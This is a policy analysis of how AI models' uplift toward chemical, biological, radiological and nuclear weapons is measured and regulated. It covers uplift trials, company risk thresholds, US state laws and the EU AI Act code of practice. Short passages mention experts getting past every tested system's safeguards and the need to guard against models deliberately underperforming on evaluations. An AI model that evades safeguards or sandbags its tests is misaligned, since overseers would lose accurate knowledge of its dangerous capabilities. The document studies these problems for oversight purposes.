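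A computer-based trial published the same month showed more directly that models often did better alone than when novices used them. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology questions and problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But on SecureBio's virology test, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times.

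The two trials used models of about the same age, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. A novice can copy the model's answer in a computer task, but in a laboratory they have to notice when the answer is wrong and then do the physical work.

### A fixed rule for deciding what counts

Different definitions also make trials hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues published their threshold-exceedance framework in July 2026 to settle the definitions before anyone collects data. It works in six steps:

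1. *Recruit people within set limits.* Most classes require a little relevant education, because someone with none could not act on a model's guidance, and all of them exclude experts. More than 7,000 invitations produced 527 usable participants across the four CBRN classes.
2. *Fix the scenario.* Everyone in a class gets the same imagined attacker, goal and budget, and writes a plan that covers the same stages.
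3. *Form three groups.* One group writes a plan without a model and revises it with the model on a second day. Another writes a plan without a model and then stops. The last group has the model from the start.
4. *Grade the plans blind.* At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security rate each plan.
5. *Apply the main rule.* Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure, the improvement is statistically significant after correction and equals at least 10% of the measure's range. This must hold both for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that they revised with it.
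6. *Check the supporting criteria.* Experts must judge at least 10% of the sampled conversations to be as good as expert teaching, and the model must have given technical instruction for more than 70% of the plans. The experts' estimate of the assisted plans' chances must also exceed a benchmark based on real plots.

The tested model, which Gupta and colleagues do not name, gave expert-level instruction often enough to meet that criterion in all four classes, including in 19% of biology conversations and 69% of chemistry conversations. However, it met the main rule only in the radiological class. Amazon then added training data and filters to address the problem, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Few published trials have gone on to check whether a safeguard worked.

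The benchmarks in the last step are less reliable than they look. The framework sets the chemical benchmark for delivering a weapon at 55% because 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots led to the use of an agent. The radiological benchmark is 7% because only 3 of 42 recorded plots reached that stage. The experts gave assisted chemical plans an average chance of 11% and radiological plans 23%. The radiological plans passed partly because so few past plotters had succeeded, and one or two more incidents in the record would have changed the benchmark noticeably.

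The comparison of revised plans is also flawed. The group that revised with the model had four more hours to work, and no group revised without a model, so some of any improvement could come from the extra time. Requiring uplift to appear in plans written from scratch as well limits this problem but makes the rule strict. A real effect would not count as material if it appeared only in plans written from scratch, or if it was too small to detect with groups of about 45 people. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates remain predictions. Gupta and colleagues expect future users to recalibrate the thresholds as models improve.

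### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI also criticised how companies report their trials, citing Anthropic's acquisition trial as an example. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only score, which was 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, which no model could reach if the scale stopped at 100%. Anthropic's report did not give the scale's range, and the company did not publish its grading rubric.

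Outside testers were trusted more than the companies because of the companies' incentives. Results from different companies were also hard to compare. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

The companies can argue that a detailed rubric for planning a biological attack would be hazardous, and Ho and Berg accept that this is partly true, but it doesn't justify leaving out the range of a score. A better defense is that Anthropic only had to judge whether it could rule out the danger, and a worrying result leaves that in doubt even if the trial was small and opaque.

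Their other main complaint was that existing trials tested only text, which Hong and colleagues have since addressed with a laboratory trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, and staff from several AI companies helped design and run it. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and described their methods in detail. Ho and Berg had warned that even a laboratory trial could overstate or understate the risk, and both of their reasons apply here. The participants got a working laboratory for free, which a real attacker would have to find or build. They also had only eight weeks, and presumably less determination than someone planning an attack.

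### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, a successor to the models the participants had used. The explanation of what had gone wrong in DNA assembly followed in November 2026. During the eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave both to the participants partway through, so the trial does not measure the effect of any single model.

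One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that a rigorous trial takes many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a question set that soon became too easy for models to be a useful test.

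METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using them to interpret the quicker tests done at each release. The 2025 trial would then serve as a baseline. If a later trial found that models raised the success rate by, say, 15 percentage points, officials would know that something had changed since mid-2025. Developers should also build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters can take months to develop.

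The proposal allows a few months of uncertainty after each release, on the assumption that a company can tighten its safeguards if the next trial goes badly. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's own servers, but it does not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

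## Company risk thresholds and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois

Test results rarely settle how a company should release a new model. In a safety framework, a company publishes in advance which capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A company's framework can therefore matter in court.

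### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

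The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It has "Critical" capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

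Both companies compare the model's help with a baseline from the past. Anthropic's example for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Keeping these dates fixed matters because if a company compared each model only with the previous year's, every step might look small even if the gains over several years were large.

Radiological and nuclear weapons get less attention than chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves them in a category for further research. Anthropic's thresholds covered all four CBRN classes in 2025, but the two that replaced them in 2026 name only chemical and biological weapons.

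### Decisions in 2025 and September 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower of its thresholds at the time. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports evidence including the small acquisition trial described earlier, expert red-teaming, virology questions and LAB-Bench. Because the evidence could not rule out meaningful uplift, the company released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections. These include filters on inputs and outputs, exemptions for trusted users, repeated attempts to break the filters, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and tighter security for the model's weights.

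OpenAI took the same precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High and switched on the safeguards for that level.

Both companies added protections even though they were uncertain whether these were needed. This required relatively little sacrifice, because the filters cover a narrow range of topics and both products still went on sale. A company would probably demand much stronger evidence before it accepted a threshold that required it to cancel a release.

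The higher threshold was at issue in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of protection. Before the release, Anthropic used automated tests and evaluations run by people to check whether the model could replace the rare expertise described in CB-2, and concluded that it could not.

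MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined the public evidence for this conclusion and noted how much of it depended on labour-intensive human evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Human evaluations may better show whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. The threshold also requires a judgement about something that has never happened, since no team has designed and used such a weapon with a model in place of a specialist.

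Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). There may have been good reasons for the revision, but within a few months the company wrote the threshold, revised it, ran the tests and decided that its model did not meet it.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature tried to give the state more control through a bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. It aimed to prevent harms including the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties.

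Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test a model before release and keep the ability to shut it down. From 2026, they would also have needed an annual audit by an outside firm. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling one of the listed harms. Developers would still have chosen the tests, but a court could have decided that the remaining risk was unreasonable, regardless of the company's protocol.

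The highest penalties applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model just above the cost limit, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the next bill, SB 53, as a weaker successor intended to put those recommendations into law.

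### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but they do not need a safety framework.

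The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. One listed route is "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. Because this covers all four classes, a developer's framework under the law must address radiological and nuclear weapons even if its voluntary policy does not.

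The definition also contains a simple uplift test, which excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. The text gives no method for measuring "expert-level assistance", so the measure depends on the developer's own thresholds.

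A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds, assesses models against them, applies mitigations, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove details that would endanger public safety, but it must describe the type of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

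California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An event involving CBRN weapons generally counts as an incident only if the harm has already occurred. Developers do not have to report a test result above their own threshold as an incident.

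Breaking these rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Two provisions could matter more than that amount suggests. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, who would often include the people running a company's CBRN tests, if they report a substantial danger.

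*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law does not require developers to mitigate the risks they find. That is a fair reading. A company must describe its approach to mitigation in its framework and then follow it, so the level of protection depends on what the company chose to write.

### New York and Illinois

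New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

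She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its publication requirements for developers now closely follow SB 53, and it no longer contains the ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a computation-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

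The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York gave itself a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tried to solve this in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the act generally tracks the California and New York regimes. As in those states, large developers must publish a framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. The summaries must be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies.

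The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act has detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so members of the public cannot sue under it.

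Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check of compliance with the act's framework requirements. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run or released a model without the promised filters. A company that set a lenient threshold and applied it correctly could still get a clean audit. The audit requirement is also narrower than independent CBRN testing, because an auditor can confirm that a virology evaluation took place without repeating it.

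### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider auditors' technical expertise, methods and independence. Auditors may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

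The bill was much more ambitious when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. According to the successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and each body would have needed a plan for specific dangers, including CBRN threats. If the developer of a certified model was sued for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but might also have drawn them to the most lenient certifier. The legislature removed the CBRN plans and the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case.

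AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct covered audits. Registered auditors must not look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The legislature dropped an earlier provision that would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. However, an auditor who hopes to work for a client in the following year may also be reluctant to criticise it.

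Illinois will therefore require audits a year before California has a registry of auditors, and before anyone has much experience auditing CBRN thresholds. SB 813 could help if its working groups agree on sound methods that auditors in other states can use.

### When the developer writes the rules

A law that holds a company to its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the policy shows how this could happen. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason before it answered. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

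No law penalised these lapses at the time. Under SB 53, a large developer could face a civil penalty if it broke similar promises in its legally required framework. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to leave exact dates and test methods out of the framework, although the promises cannot be checked without them.

A company can also change its policy shortly before having to apply it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it.

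Anthropic changed its policy much more in February 2026. The original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors do not.

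For CB-2, Anthropic's current policy includes a recommendation that the industry adopt protections strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, probably with security roughly equal to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It does not commit to providing the protections it thinks adequate safety would require. For CB-1, by contrast, it still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

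The company's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It has also made separate commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

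The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism can be justified even if Anthropic's reasoning about competition is correct, because the original promise was valuable largely for being unconditional. The competition argument is also a good argument for legislation, because a rule that binds every large developer removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is adequate.

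SB 53 does not give anyone the power to block a change to a company's framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. The law would have made a rewrite like Anthropic's public but would not have prevented it.

Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, which further complicates the legal position. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense rather than the statutory one. A developer could put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and promise less in the legally required document. The attorney general might respond that both documents fit the statute's definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. In any case, the ban on misleading statements about risk management would apply to the voluntary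 policy.

### Why the laws do not name a test

Defenders of these laws usually argue that a test written into a statute would become obsolete as quickly as WMDP did. Anthropic similarly says of its own policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a legislature that meets for part of the year would find this even harder.

This is a convincing argument against putting a particular score into law, but a weaker one for leaving the whole threshold to the developer. A statute could define the unacceptable outcome, as SB 1047 did, or direct an agency to choose the tests and replace them when they saturate. SB 53 does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine who is covered.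 The department does not have to consider in this review whether the developers' CBRN thresholds are good enough.

SB 53 puts some outside pressure on companies by requiring them to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If specialists agree on a good way to report CBRN tests, a company that ignores it will at least have to explain its approach.

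STREAM is a candidate standard for reporting these tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and designed its first version for chemical and biological question sets. A developer following STREAM explains which threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The standard comes with a three-page template, so following it should not take much work.

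STREAM addresses problems that Ho and Berg found in company reports, such as missing details about elicitation. It does not set a passing score or judge whether the test was a good choice, so a company could report a weak test thoroughly, but readers could then see that it was weak.

Comparisons of the frameworks suggest that companies could improve them considerably. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying one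 another. The scores depend on the chosen criteria and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Most of these frameworks assume that safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable to release. Outside tests partly support this assumption. UK AISI, the British government's model-testing body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested, but that for some models this had gone from taking minutes to taking hours. Safeguards this strong would stop many casual users and delay skilled ones. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections will keep meeting its own standard against attackers who continually adapt.

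None of the three state laws sets a minimum for how long a filter must withstand an expert attack. An Illinois auditor will be able to check whether a company tested its filters as promised, but the company decides what result is good enough.

### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It declared a policy of replacing differing state rules with a light national framework. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. It also directed officials to use some federal funding as leverage over states and to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

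An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. The states kept legislating after the order. New York completed its amendments in March 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315 in July and California passed its auditor laws in September. But the order makes these laws a less secure basis for long-term investment. A firm deciding whether to hire virologists and weapons specialists for audits in 2028 has to consider the chance that Congress or a court will remove the requirement before then.

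## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe, and neither Congress nor a US court can override it. Unlike the three state laws, it requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks they find. One article determines which models pose a "systemic risk", and another requires developers to evaluate those models. The Act does not name any CBRN test, but a voluntary code of practice explains what a good evaluation involves.

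### How a model enters the category

A systemic risk under the Act is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. One example in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) is the risk that a model makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The example comes from recital 110 of the Act. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties.

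The European Commission's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can fall into the category. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

The article mentions benchmarks as a way to assess capabilities, but in practice computation does most of the work. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

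C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold regardless of whether the model can answer questions about virology.

Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Only a low test score can therefore help a developer change a model's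 legal status.

The Commission must update the computation threshold when technology makes it outdated. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding measures of capability.

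### The duty to evaluate and the list of risks

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate each one with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (text from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). They must also document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The wording implies that standardised protocols exist, but companies were still mostly using their own methods for CBRN risks when the evaluation duty took effect on 2 August 2025.

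The code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. The final text of the relevant part, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess for each model in the category: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

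The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The companies' own thresholds for novices and for expert teams address similar risks but mostly leave out radiological and nuclear weapons.

A signatory can't leave out any of the four CBRN classes entirely. But the code treats CBRN as a single risk and does not clearly require separate tests for each class, so a company might study biology in depth and cover the rest in a few paragraphs. This would be a mistake, because Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material benefit only in the radiological class.

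### What counts as a rigorous test

The code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. Its example methods include question sets, red-teaming, uplift trials and stand-ins for classified material. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unanticipated abilities.

The tests must be internally valid (accurate in the test setting), externally valid (informative about behaviour outside that setting) and reproducible by other researchers. A developer can show internal validity with, for example, a large enough sample and enough statistical power. Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial would have been hard to defend as internally valid, because it had 8 to 10 people in each condition.

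Testers must also use suitable tools, instructions and further training to get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That minimum is enough for question sets and expert red-teaming, and perhaps for a short trial in which people write plans. It is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which lasted eight weeks.

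A developer can skip some of these requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model the developer knows well. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect materially more risk. Models released before the code can serve as reference models. Saturated benchmarks are dangerous here because they can hide the newer model's greater capability. The code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement errors.

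### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Signatories set their own risk tiers, as they do in their voluntary frameworks. But for each of the four listed risks, the code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must also say which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

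The company then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the tests missed something, that the model will become more capable after testing, and that attackers will get around the safeguards. This partly answers the objection that current tests are too weak to support legal duties, because a company with weak tests should need a wider margin. But the code gives no formula for the margin, so two companies with the same evidence could reach different conclusions.

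If the risk is unacceptable, a signatory may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem. It may have to restrict access or withdraw a model already on sale. This is stricter than the voluntary policy of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but the company decides what risk is acceptable and could take its competitors into account when it does so.

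The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, given how the company plans to release the model. The code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and keeping the model's parameters private at first. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. None of the three state laws has such a rule. But the code does not specify how many hours a filter should withstand experts' attempts to bypass it.

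The code sets a more concrete minimum for security against theft. Signatories must plan to defend their models against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to steal them. They are exempt if an open-weight model is already more capable than theirs, since a thief would then gain little.

### Independent evaluators and reports to the AI Office

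Qualified outside evaluators must normally test a model for each systemic risk before its release. There are two exemptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model. The second applies if the company searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty. Few organisations can run serious tests on biological weapons, let alone nuclear ones, so companies may use the second exemption fairly often.

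Outside testing continues after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. SB 53 only requires developers to state how much outsiders were involved.

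The AI Office receives a report on each model by the day of release. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends a shorter version first. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also contain all relevant test results and describe how the testers scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities.

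For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. From these samples, a biologist at the AI Office might notice that a model scored low because it refused to answer or because the testers' software failed.

The report must be complete, except where national security law requires a company to remove information. An American developer that tested its model against classified nuclear information may therefore have to withhold the results. Companies have to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

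A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so people may already be using the model by the time the office disagrees with the company's reasoning.

### Signing and not signing

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with Article 55. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to comply on the points the standard covers, a stronger benefit than the code provides. Companies that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

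The Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", TechInformed reported. xAI therefore has the same CBRN commitments as OpenAI, which signed the full code.

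No Chinese company was on the initial list, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026. In 2025, Ho and Berg had found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek ran biological evaluations. xAI and Mistral have since promised to run them and send the results to a regulator. DeepSeek and Alibaba must still comply with Article 55 if they offer a model in the EU that falls into the systemic risk category, but the AI Office will have to assess whatever method they choose.

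### Fines and the AI Office's own capacity

The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. On 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it gained the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

It can also impose fines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

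Maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate.

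The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the AI Office does not need its own virologists and weapons specialists for every case. It still needs staff who can choose those experts, tell them what to test and understand the results.

In July 2025 the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the chapter, they called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team responsible for the Act. They praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow the latest AI developments. They thought the British institute, UK AISI, recruited better, though it had no law to enforce, because it sought out candidates, paid technical staff unusually well for a government body and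 hired quickly.

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, also ran a pool of 15 external experts between September 2024 and June 2025. They wrote studies and advised on matters such as computation thresholds and how to classify models, but did not test models for the AI Office.

### Two studies of law and measurement

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025), a member of that pool, considered whether safety benchmarks could help decide which models pose systemic risk. He reviewed existing benchmarks and proposed a way to use them, but ran no experiment. He reasons that a model that does poorly on general tests may still be able to help with an attack, so he recommends classifying models by both their general capabilities and their tendency to produce harmful output.

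He suggests testing in two stages to limit costs. Every general-purpose model would undergo relatively cheap capability tests and a check for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those intended for high-risk uses, would then undergo detailed tests for dangers such as CBRN misuse. A group of experts would update the tests, probably every six months.

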